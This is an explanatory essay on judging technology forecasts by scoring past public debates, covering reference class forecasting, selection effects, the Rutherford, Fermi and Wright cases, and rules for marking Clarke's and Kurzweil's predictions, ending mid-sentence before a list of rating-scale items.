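# Testing Predictions About Transformative Technology Against the Record of Past Debates

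## Why past debates are used to test predictions about technology

Researchers study historical debates about technology to learn how well people predict transformative technologies, which are those expected to change the economy or society about as much as electricity or industrialisation did. A historical debate is a past public disagreement, with named people on at least two sides, about what a technology would do or when it would arrive. Researchers establish what happened afterwards and count how often each side was right. They do this to judge how much weight similar arguments deserve today, before anyone can check them.

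In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen said he thought nuclear war was a much greater danger than artificial intelligence (AI), because nuclear weapons already exist and work, whereas the danger from AI depends on advances that he would not take for granted on any time frame. He then asked the question behind such studies, which is how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future, and told readers not to "just select on those who are famous because they got some big things right".

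Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied to Cowen in an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He pointed to expert surveys, the forecasting website Metaculus and extrapolations of economic growth, and concluded that it was hard to put the probability of transformative AI this century below about one in three. Such arguments do not answer Cowen's question. A person may find no flaw in them and still doubt the conclusion, because people who argued the same way in earlier decades may mostly have been wrong. Karnofsky addressed that doubt in June 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, which reported on the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three writers famous for their fiction.

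Cowen's condition about fame matters because luck alone can give some people impressive records. If a thousand people toss a coin to answer each of ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right. If that person becomes famous for it, a historian who samples famous predictors will mistake the luck for foresight.

Ordinary arguments about forecasting suffer from the same kind of selection. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a survey for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) observed that most of them are purely anecdotal. People who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, and skeptics list ones that failed badly. Even if every example is accurate, the lists don't settle the question, because neither side counts the predictions it left out. Without that count, nobody can calculate a hit rate, the share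 of judged predictions that came true.

Old predictions can be checked without waiting for their outcomes. Collecting new forecasts and waiting would be better, but much slower. Muehlhauser calls a series of well-designed experiments of this sort the ideal, but each would take ten years or more to yield a result, and using the first to improve the second would take decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and the last of the forecasts don't come due until 2026.

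### Reference class forecasting

Planners already use large numbers of past cases to correct their own expectations. The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how novels of that type sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty, and that this makes plans too optimistic. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Kahneman and Tversky therefore advised planners to ask how long such projects usually last. This method is now called reference class forecasting, where the reference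 class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to inform a judgement about the present one.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman's career. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

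Kahneman and Tversky also gave a rule for combining the two kinds of information:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (first estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions of this type and what later happened. If past predictions bore no relation to outcomes, ρ is 0 and the forecaster should use the class average, while if they were perfect, ρ is 1 and the first estimate stands. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and the publisher correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that 80 per cent into a rough value for ρ by doubling it and subtracting one, which gives 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

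Project planners have adopted a simpler version. They choose a class of completed projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it. For the UK Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi assembled a class of 172 finished road projects. Four-fifths of them had overrun their budgets by 32 per cent or less. A road planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending would therefore add 32 per cent, turning a £100 million estimate into £132 million. From August 2004, local authorities applying for transport funding had to make adjustments of this kind.

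### When the class consists of predictions

A new technology may have no class of similar projects to compare it with. Kahneman and Tversky gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, and they thought that forecasters of such things had little or no distributional information to use. For some cases, they suggested comparing the percentages by which projects exceeded their budgets. These are easier to compare than the development costs of unlike technologies, since an overrun depends largely on how realistic the planners were. A class of predictions extends this idea. Aircraft and computers have little in common as machines, but people made predictions about both, and a researcher can check how often those predictions came true.

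The curriculum team could have used "seven to ten years" from its class directly as a forecast, but a class of predictions yields only an estimate of reliability, something like the ρ in the formula above. A forecaster can use that estimate to decide how far to discount a confident claim about a new technology, but still needs some average or default expectation to move towards.

Past predictions are also harder to study than past construction projects. Nobody has a complete list of them like the one a transport department can make of the roads it has built. Careful readers may disagree about whether a sentence written in 1964 came true, whereas accountants will usually agree about an overrun. A high hit rate may also mean only that the predictor stuck to easy claims.

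People in present-day disputes already argue from past predictions, and they disagree about which ones are comparable. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends a report that uses comparisons with biology to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. According to Karnofsky, much of the criticism by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky amounted to telling the report's supporters to look at their reference class, earlier attempts to predict AI's arrival from biology. Karnofsky replied that, as he understood those earlier forecasts, the comparison did little to undermine the report. An argument from past predictions is therefore no stronger than the case that they resemble the prediction in dispute.

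A deeper objection is that a forecast from precedent may fail to predict outcomes that lie outside all precedent, as Flyvbjerg concedes, and a transformative technology would be such an outcome. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a fallible predictor can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly declaring many others exceptional. That seems right as a rule for someone who makes many predictions and for whom every mistake is equally serious, but it is weaker when one missed case would matter more than a great many false alarms. A poor record among bold predictors is a reason to give each new bold prediction less weight, but it is far from proof that none will come true.

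### What a debate adds to a lone prediction

A researcher who finds a single correct prediction in an old magazine cannot easily tell whether it took any insight, because everyone at the time may have expected the same. The record of a debate also includes the alternative, in the words of someone who believed it, so the researcher can compare two answers to the same question instead of having to imagine what a less perceptive person would have written.

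Debaters also give reasons for their predictions. Where those reasons survive, a scorer can check whether a technology failed because of the obstacle the sceptic named or because of something neither side had considered. This matters because a sceptic who was right by accident is a poor model for sceptics today. Karnofsky noted that his three science-fiction writers had offered little or no reasoning and no probabilities, so a scorer can judge only whether their predictions came true.

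A past dispute is also some evidence that the question was hard. If informed people at the time took opposite sides, the answer was probably not obvious to them, however obvious it looks now. But a question can seem to have been open when it wasn't, because one side may have consisted of cranks or the two sides may have meant different things by the same word. The researcher therefore has to check that the opponents knew the subject and were contradicting each other.

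### The steps of a study

Before choosing any cases, the researcher lists the debates, authors or documents that are eligible. This list is called the sampling frame, and the researcher selects cases from it by a stated rule. The researcher then extracts claims from the selected texts. A claim is a single statement about the future that is precise enough for someone to mark it right or wrong. One paragraph of an old essay may contain several claims or none. The researcher resolves each claim by deciding whether it came true, failed or cannot be judged. The hit rate is the number of claims that came true divided by the number that either came true or failed.

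A hit rate means little without a chance baseline, or null model, which is the score that a stated rule using no insight would have earned on the same claims. One such rule, the status quo rule, always predicts no notable change. Another might use a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in a given period.

An invented example shows why the hit rate must be compared with that of the status quo rule, which always predicts little change. Suppose 30 of 50 resolved claims came true, a hit rate of 60 per cent. Of the 50, 26 predicted a change, and 12 of those came true. The other 24 predicted little change, and 18 of those came true. The status quo rule would have been right about the 14 changes that never happened and the 18 correct predictions of little change, or 32 claims in all (64 per cent). The predictors therefore did slightly worse than a rule that requires no knowledge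 of technology. If instead 40 claims had predicted a change, with 25 coming true, and 10 had predicted little change, with 5 coming true, the hit rate would still have been 60 per cent, but the rule would have scored only 40 per cent.

The order of the steps protects researchers from the temptation to drop an awkward debate or reinterpret a vague claim once they can see the score. Some of that temptation is unconscious. Kahneman and Tversky warned that experts who judge from memory how predictable something was may overrate its predictability because they know the outcome, a tendency now called hindsight bias. They also warned that such experts may recall mainly surprises and occasions when a strong first impression proved right.

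### Muehlhauser's survey of long-range forecasts

Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead tend to be, and how much Open Philanthropy should rely on them in making grants. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts and found only a few. He considered scoring some himself but decided that the results would not be worth the effort. He then commissioned a new study from the researchers behind one of the more transparent existing ones. According to the notes that Open Philanthropy published with the survey, the researchers treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first occur in about a certain year, which led to counterintuitive verdicts in many cases. Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, for seven reasons.

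1. Forecasters often wrote too vaguely. A forecast of 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and a scorer can hold that figure against measurements after deciding how near is near enough. A forecast of 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions, that came true in quite different decades.
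2. The facts needed to check a precise forecast may be missing. One forecaster in 1967 expected about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources, which disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from the age of 15.
3. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time has done well if he gave each forecast a 50 per cent chance and badly if he gave each 90 per cent. Words such as "possibly" and "likely" do not tell a scorer which it was.
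4. Most exercises allow no comparison with a baseline. Anyone can build a fine record by predicting that the world will still hold more than five billion people in ten years. Tetlock gave his experts fixed sets of answers, so he knew that a random guess would be right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Long-range exercises seldom permit such a calculation.
5. Forecasters had unclear or weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the organisers nor the funders of even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check them.
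6. Few studies can show what made some forecasts better than others, because hardly any assigned people to different methods at random.
7. The old exercises may differ too much from present ones, both in the questions that people asked and in the methods and training that they had.

The existing collections cannot settle whether long-range forecasts are bad, which is as much a problem for Cowen's scepticism as for Karnofsky's confidence.

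Debates ease some of these difficulties. Muehlhauser complained that long-range forecasting exercises seldom had several forecasters answer the same questions, and a debate has at least two people answering one question. Where no statistical baseline exists, a scorer can compare the rival answers, and may be able to tell which was closer even when neither was precise. Facing an opponent in print also gives a debater some reason to be careful, although the reward may go to the more persuasive side instead of the more accurate one. However, debaters are no more likely than other people to have attached probabilities to their claims, and nobody assigned them at random to be optimists or sceptics. Debates also leave the problem of relevance unsolved, since a score from old debates is relevant to a present one only if the researcher chose debates that resemble it.

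## Choosing which debates to include

A researcher studying how accurate past sceptics were can start with a list of debates, authors, documents or technologies. Each kind of list leaves out some cases, and sometimes those cases would have changed the result.

### Debates, authors, documents and technologies

Researchers find past debates through histories, and historians mostly write about disputes that turned out to matter. Even a complete list of debates would include only questions that people disagreed about in public. It would leave out technologies that everyone expected or that nobody imagined.

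A researcher who starts with a list of authors can read everything each person wrote and count the bad guesses along with the good ones. But one person's predictions usually rest on the same few assumptions, so a hundred claims by one writer are much weaker evidence about predictors in general than one claim from each of a hundred writers. The authors who come to mind also tend to be famous, like Karnofsky's three science-fiction writers. A researcher can also pick unrepresentative examples from one author's work. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a critical essay, began as an attempt to show that some dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Eliezer Yudkowsky's career. Its writer admits using the examples that "immediately came to mind" and later doubting whether they were the main ones.

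A document such as a magazine's yearly list of promising inventions has fixed contents, so nobody can drop embarrassing entries unnoticed. But the list also reflects its compilers' interests, so the results of a study of one magazine may depend more on its editors' choices than on how well people forecast.

A researcher who starts from technologies can look for debates about each one and note where there were none. A list drawn up from memory is likely to favour technologies that worked, because those are the ones people remember. Everyone who called the aeroplane impossible was wrong, so the sceptics in a sample of aeroplanes and nuclear reactors will all be mistaken. A sample of airships and supersonic airliners would make the enthusiasts look just as mistaken.

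### Four selection effects

People are more likely to retell a debate if its outcome is famous. Suppose that an enthusiast and a sceptic argued over each of 100 technologies, and that 20 of the technologies succeeded, so the sceptics were right in 80 of the debates. If later writers retell 18 of the 20 debates about successes but only 16 of the 80 about failures, a researcher will find 34 debates. The sceptics will have been right in 16 of those, or 47 per cent, so they will appear slightly less accurate than chance even though every account in the sample is true.

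A predictor's fame also affects which predictions are remembered. Historians care about the doubt that the physicist Enrico Fermi expressed in conversation in 1939 because he went on to build the first nuclear reactor. If a less successful physicist voiced the same doubt that year, hardly anyone had reason to remember it. The private doubts that survive therefore come disproportionately from inventors who later proved themselves wrong by succeeding.

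Records also survive unevenly. Printed arguments last longer than spoken ones, and a good quotation may circulate for a century after people have lost track of its source. If a technology's enthusiasts wrote books while its sceptics dismissed it only in conversation, a researcher may conclude that it had hardly any opponents.

Finally, researchers usually want questions that events have settled, but this requirement favours enthusiasts when claims have no date. A working machine refutes the claim that such a machine is impossible and confirms the claim that one will be possible someday, but no number of years without one can settle either claim. A study that counts only settled questions will therefore leave out sceptics who were right and enthusiasts who were wrong, if they gave no date. Claims with dates avoid this problem because they can be checked once the date passes, whichever side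 was right.

Muehlhauser's earlier blog post, *Futurism's Track Record* (2014), included technologies that nobody had yet shown to be feasible or infeasible. He judged these by which way informed opinion was moving. Few intellectuals in 1955 thought that machines could match human intelligence, but more did by 1980 and more still by 2014, so he counted the question as trending in favour of early believers such as Alan Turing and against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. This method keeps open questions in the sample, but informed opinion can shift for bad reasons, and such a study is meant partly to test how reliable it is. After reading many old predictions, Muehlhauser also had the impression that educated opinion almost always massively underestimates what will become feasible, and that futurists judge feasibility far better but are often too optimistic about dates. His favourable view of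 futurists on feasibility deserves less weight, because undated claims that something is feasible can be confirmed but not refuted.

### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

Two well-known arguments about AI rest partly on a few failed forecasts. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we should be sceptical of it but should not "bet our lives against it", because their record is not good enough. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to the work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Michael Aird replied to both in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). He largely agreed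 with their conclusions but thought their examples were less clear-cut than they had suggested.

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". The next morning, according to Ord, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off further ones. Aird drew attention to a footnote where Ord explains that Szilard looked for a method because Rutherford's confidence had annoyed him, and that there is some debate about exactly when Szilard found it and how much of the problem he had solved. Ord also raises the possibility that Rutherford saw a potential weapon and was deliberately hiding it.

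Aird thought Rutherford's error was less surprising because his dismissal had inspired the discovery. A commenter on Aird's essay replied that this made technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to have that effect. The commenter seems right about predictability, but the case is a poor guide to how often experts err, because few dismissals provoke anyone to refute them. If Rutherford was concealing what he knew, his remark was not a forecast. Ord answers that the remark would have misled the public either way. Aird accepts this only for subjects where experts have a motive to mislead.

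Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and by the end of 1942 he was running one in Chicago. Asked what he meant by "remote", he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky reports the same estimate as 90 per cent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which is arithmetically equivalent but sounds much worse. Aird pointed out that Fermi may have judged the odds well, since things with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Only a larger and fairly chosen set of his predictions could show whether he had. Another commenter argued that a listener misled by the word "remote" is no better off than one who receives a wrong forecast. That matters to anyone relying on experts' verbal estimates, but it is a failure of communication, which Fermi corrected in this case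 when asked what he meant.

Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years away. He says he did not keep the citation, so a careful study could not use the remark.

Wilbur Wright is supposed to have predicted in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he and his brother Orville achieved it. As evidence, Ord cites a 1908 speech in Paris in which Wright recalled telling Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". Aird suggested that Wright may have invented the story to make the achievement more impressive, misremembered after seven years, or been venting frustration rather than making a prediction. In *Accountability for Everyday Prophets*, the writer David Brin says Wright reportedly claimed in 1901 that nobody would master flight for a thousand years, and supposes that he was in a foul mood.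 The prediction cannot be scored without knowing which figure Wright gave.

Ord adds that a "staggering list" of eminent scientists thought flight impossible or decades away, but names none of them. Yudkowsky refers to an unsourced list of such quotations. Aird looked up the first and last quotations on it. The first appeared genuine, but he found the last only on other pages that also gave no source.

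Yudkowsky's fourth example is the surprise of the public, most of whom learned of atomic weapons from headlines about Hiroshima. Aird replied that the work was a wartime secret. Harry Truman did not hear of it while vice-president, although Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had programmes of their own and Soviet leaders knew of the American one. The example shows that governments can hide a technology, but it is weak evidence of how well outsiders forecast one developed in the open.

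Even if all four cases were clear failures, they would not yield a failure rate. Aird's reasoning can be illustrated with 10,000 expert forecasts about technology, 99 per cent of them correct. The other 100 are wrong, and a writer looking for four bad ones will find them. The writer will also find four if only 1 per cent of the forecasts are correct. Finding four failures is therefore almost equally likely in both scenarios and provides little evidence of which is true. If the four forecasts were instead drawn at random, the chance that all of them were wrong would be about 1 in 100 million in the first scenario and 96 per cent in the second.

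The hand-picked cases still prove that an expert's denial can be wrong, which is enough for Ord's more cautious claim. They can also set a minimum for how common surprises are. If historians agreed on the 100 most important inventions, and two of them had taken nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2 per cent of important inventions would have been surprises. Yudkowsky's broader argument needs more evidence. He concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, and argues that ignorance feels the same whether the breakthrough is two years off or fifty. To test this, a researcher would also have to collect the cases where "decades away" was correct and see whether experts said it any less often as the date approached.

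Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had all drawn on the same few examples. He guessed that they had influenced one another, but suggested that clear failures by relevant experts might also be hard to find. He had not searched for other examples.

### Technologies that nobody listed

Predictors can also fail by never mentioning a technology that turns out to be important. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked for such omissions in the lists of ten emerging technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* published in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The editors had promised technologies that would soon have "a profound impact on the economy and on how we live and work".

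Funk took this to mean large sales. He searched for market reports on each of the 40 technologies, mostly with figures for 2015, and used $10 billion in sales as the threshold for success. When a term was ambiguous, he tended to choose the larger market, using sales of "big data" for "data mining" and of "smart grids" for "power grid control". He excluded seven entries, including "mechatronics" and "untangling code", because they were too vague or broad to measure. Of the remaining 33, four had passed $10 billion and 14 had sales below $100 million. He then searched the business press for technologies introduced after 2003 that had passed $10 billion by 2015 but that the magazine had never listed, and found eight.

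| Annual sales | Listed by the magazine | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | Data mining | Smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion), the Internet of Things ($130 billion) |
| $50–100 billion | None | Tablet computers ($60 billion) |
| $10–50 billion | Power grid control, biometrics, distributed storage | Social networking ($23.6 billion), financial technology ($20 billion), e-books ($14.5 billion in the US alone), wearable computing ($13.8 billion) |

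Of the 40 technologies that the editors chose, 4 became large, or 10 per cent. (Funk also gives 2.5 per cent in one place, which fits only the one technology with sales above $100 billion.) Those 4 were a third of the 12 large technologies in the table. The true share is probably lower, because Funk says that his list of omissions is incomplete.

Funk compiled that list knowing which technologies had succeeded, and the result depends on how he named them. He credits the editors with distributed storage, which he equates with cloud storage, but counts cloud computing as a miss. They had also listed wireless sensor networks, which overlap with the Internet of Things, and grid computing, an earlier way of sharing distant computers. A more generous scorer could count two of the three largest omissions as predicted. The result also depends on when the list is scored. Natural language processing,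 from the 2001 list, had sales of $1–5 billion when Funk wrote, and has since produced chatbots. Funk argues that forecasts looking more than 10 or 15 years ahead are too long-range for most decision-makers to use. That may hold for a city choosing equipment, but a debate about a transformative technology may reasonably look further ahead.

His explanation for the omissions is more persuasive than the exact count. The editors consulted experts, apparently mostly university researchers, and many of the entries sound like research fields, such as glycomics, metabolomics and synthetic biology. The large technologies they left out were products and services that became practical as chips, memory and internet connections improved. Another group of advisers might have missed different technologies.

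The same gap is worse in a class made only of debates. If nobody in 2003 was arguing about whether smartphones would change daily life, a study of that year's debates would have no entry for smartphones and so would record no mistake about them. The debaters could have an excellent hit rate and still have overlooked most of what was coming.

Proving that nobody foresaw something is hard. When a reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that futurists had failed to predict home computers and the web, another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 short story. A third objected that magazines had printed so much science fiction that one could find a match for almost any later invention. A researcher can settle such arguments only by naming in advance which publications to search. If the magazine that printed Leinster's story is on the list, the story counts,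 and so do all the wrong guesses in that magazine.

### Different classes, different answers

Even a fair sample leaves the reference class problem, which is that every case belongs to many classes and the estimate can depend on which one is used. Synthetic biology, which appeared on the 2004 list in Funk's figures, is an example. Its chances of reaching $10 billion by 2015 could be estimated at 10 per cent from all the lists combined (4 successes in 40 entries), 20 per cent from the 2004 list alone (2 in 10), or zero from the biological entries on all the lists (none succeeded). The data do not determine which class is the right one. Nor does the fact that synthetic biology fell short, since all three estimates made failure the more likely result.

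Training in forecasting does not remove the difficulty. In Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class V* (2015), the teachers say their advice to look for comparison classes tilts people towards noticing similarities. They add that people can err by seeing too much similarity or too little.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are largely of this kind. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", each with a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. Weak skeptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis,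 are willing to predict but expect slower growth.

According to Fisher and Severini, the disputants differ on three questions, none of which can be settled by scientific proof: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and how we would recognise it, what time span it makes sense to predict over, and whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. The answers to the last two depend on how you interpret history. Kurzweil built his case for acceleration partly on data from Modis. Kurzweil agrees that each technology grows along an S-curve, fast at first and then levelling off, but holds that new technologies take over from old ones and keep overall growth exponential. Modis thinks the whole process is an S-curve and that we are near its middle. Past data from near the middle of an S-curve can fit both views.

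A test based on past debates could merely confirm each side's assumptions if people choose their comparison cases after settling on a reading of history. A transformationalist would pick the debates over electricity and computers, while a sceptic would pick earlier announcements that a new age was about to begin.

Fisher and Severini's own examples suggest that facts are more useful in this debate than the two writers allow. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini report that American use is now around 92 per cent and still rising. On the other side, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen. Neither failure refutes a whole philosophy of history, but both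 show that people who hold these views make claims that others can check. A researcher who collected many such claims could compare the two ways of extrapolating.

Because of the reference class problem, the method can't produce a single authoritative number, but it can still be used. A researcher can choose several classes before scoring anything, preferably letting each side in the present dispute nominate one, and then report the results for all of them. If the results are close, the choice of class hardly matters. If they are far apart, an average would hide the disagreement, and readers need to see the range and argue about which class fits better. Two restrictions help, because someone who can define classes freely can always find one that gives the desired answer. A class should be defined only by features observable at the time of the debate, and its members should resemble the present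 case about as closely as they resemble one another. Perhaps no class will comfortably meet the second restriction for a technology as unusual as AI, in which case past debates would deserve less weight, whatever the scores.

### A selection protocol

The following rules for choosing debates about transformative technologies would limit the selection effects.

1. **Sampling frame.** Choose a few general newspapers, science magazines and trade journals from more than one country. Read the issues from every fifth year and list each technology that any contributor expected to transform the economy or society. Draw 60 technologies at random from the list, then search the same publications, in all years, for debates about them.
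2. **Date window.** Both sides must have published their positions between 1900 and 2010, before the outcome was known. A study carried out in 2026 then has at least 16 years of later events to examine.
3. **Inclusion.** At least two named people who knew the subject must have taken opposite sides, in print, in words that survive from the time. Some possible observation must favour one side over the other.
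4. **Unsettled questions.** A debate that events have not settled stays in the sample, and the researcher reports how many there are.
5. **Omissions.** Technologies without a debate stay on the list, marked as undebated. A second person, who has not seen the list, compiles another of technologies that did become large by a stated measure. The researcher reports what share of these the publications had discussed.
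6. **Exclusions.** The researcher publishes every rejected debate with the reason for rejecting it.

The random draw protects against a preference for famous stories, but it protects less against hindsight bias because whoever picks the magazines already knows what happened that century.

Rutherford's dispute with Szilard is a borderline case that fails the third rule. Rutherford spoke in public and within the window, but Szilard responded by looking for a way to harness atomic energy, not by publishing a disagreement. Atomic energy would very probably still be on the list of technologies. If the draw selects it, the researcher searches the publications for anyone who argued that it could be harnessed. If there is such a person, the researcher includes the debate with all its participants, and Rutherford counts as one sceptic among several.

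The researcher must leave out the exchange between Fermi, Szilard and Rabi, even though it has named experts, a real disagreement about how seriously to take the risk, and a probability. It was a private conversation, and we know about it largely because of what its participants did later. Including it would mean including every remembered conversation, and people remember the conversations of famous people.

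Kurzweil and Modis both published within the window, and they clearly contradict each other about how long rapid growth will last. Their debate is eligible if the draw selects a technology they argued about, but the researcher records it as unsettled because Kurzweil puts the decisive moment in the mid-2040s. Modis's internet forecast can be checked today, but the researcher should use it instead only if Kurzweil published a competing figure for internet adoption. If he didn't, Modis's error in that forecast does not count in Kurzweil's favor.

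## Marking dated predictions one by one

Once the texts are collected, someone must decide what each one predicted and whether it happened. These judgments can vary widely. Ray Kurzweil claims that 86 per cent of his predictions were right, while one reviewer put the figure at 7 per cent. Part of that gap comes from different rules for splitting, dating and marking claims, which a researcher can write down before marking anything.

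### From a sentence to a claim

In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Arthur C. Clarke expected the descendants of factory robots to be working as undersea explorers, builders, crime fighters, nuclear inspectors, companions and astronauts. Arb Research, a consultancy that marked Clarke's predictions in 2022, split this prediction into at least five claims, each about one job. It marked four of them true and the claim about companions false.

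Split this way, the sentence adds four hits and one miss to Clarke's record. A marker who treated it as one claim, true only if every part is true, would record a single miss, while one who judged whether it was broadly right would record a single hit. Splitting loses the least information, but it gives more weight to sentences that contain lists. Suppose nine other sentences make one claim each and three of those claims come true. Counting every claim equally gives 7 hits out of 14, or 50 per cent. Counting every sentence equally, with the sentence about robots scored as four-fifths of a hit, gives 3.8 out of 10, or 38 per cent. A study can easily report both figures.

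Claims from one passage may also depend on one another. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong had volunteers mark the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil expected intelligent roads to be in use, mainly for long journeys, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, then wondered why the second deserved separate credit. Another reader answered that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so a marker may check each. That is logically correct, but Kurzweil mentioned local roads only to limit his claim about intelligent ones, and once that claim failed, local roads were bound to be mostly conventional. A clause that only limits another claim should be marked together with that claim.

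Statements that depend on one another can distort the count further. Suppose three statements presuppose a fourth. If all four come true, the predictor scores four hits, but if the fourth fails and takes the others with it, a predictor marking his own work may count only one miss.

The number of claims in a text depends on how the reader divides it. Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of prediction in Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 when he first sampled it, and 172 separate statements when he prepared the full test.

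### Fixing the dates

Clarke wrote in *Profiles of the Future* that the time would certainly come when surgeons could operate a world away from their patients. He gave no year, so Arb assigned the claim to 1997 and marked it false, with the note "rare and dodgy". Arb also assigned 1997 to Clarke's suggestion that machines might one day build solid objects layer by layer, and marked it true because of 3D printing.

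If a grader assigns a year to an undated claim, the claim can fail as well as succeed, but Clarke then misses a deadline he never set. Arb's data file has a separate score for claims that the predictors dated themselves, which is safer to use.

Even a dated prediction needs a rule for near misses. Armstrong gave Kurzweil until 2011 because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. A reader of an earlier test had objected to this kind of allowance, arguing that when everyone expects a technology sooner or later, only predicting its timing is impressive. That seems right for wireless keyboards, but less so for an invention that most people at the time thought impossible.

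*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), a later test, gave markers stricter instructions. They had to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil had expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely. Both predictions were wrong in 2019 and arguably right a year later, because of the pandemic rather than the technology he had in mind.

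The date of marking also matters. Clarke predicted that computers able to program other computers would force thousands of programmers to retrain, and Arb marked this false for 2019. Software that writes code came into wide use within a few years, so a marker who allows a few extra years might now call the claim partly true. Most claims about new inventions can change from false to true but not back. Later marking therefore tends to give a higher hit rate, so a study should fix its closing date in advance.

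### Half-right and untestable claims

Vague words cause most of the remaining trouble. Armstrong told his volunteers to decide what "routinely" or "most" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and to give no benefit of the doubt. He also told them to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it. The prophecy "two mighty towers will fall" fails this test because it seems to describe the attacks of 11 September 2001 only in hindsight. Before the attacks, it might have meant the decline of two institutions, or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*.

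Arb gave correct claims a 2, incorrect claims a 0 and anything in between a 1. It gave a 1 to Clarke's statement that AI in 2019 would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities", noting that this was not right but not totally wrong. It also gave a 1 to his statement that television would remain the greatest source of lowest-common-denominator programming, though it considered the statement essentially unfalsifiable.

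A half-true claim and an untestable one need different treatment. Suppose 100 claims include 50 that are true, 10 half true, 10 untestable and 30 false. Counting only the true claims as correct gives 50 per cent. If the researcher gives half credit for half-truths and removes the untestable claims, the result is 55 out of 90, or 61 per cent. The researcher should also report how many claims were removed, because a predictor who is usually too vague to test has a different fault from one who is usually wrong.

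Conditional predictions need a rule too. In 1949 Robert Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door "C.O.D." (cash on delivery) and would be yours when you paid for it. Arb read this as a forecast of commercial travel and marked it as wrong, but a reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready whenever somebody funded it. On that reading, a marker must first establish whether anyone provided enough money, and the claim stays unresolved if nobody did.

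### Eight judges and a hundred innovations

One person's marks may reflect that person's temperament, so careful studies use several markers who work separately. Muehlhauser (2016) describes an early example in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century.

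In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific experience in industry and universities to judge the list. Each rated every entry on a five-point scale:
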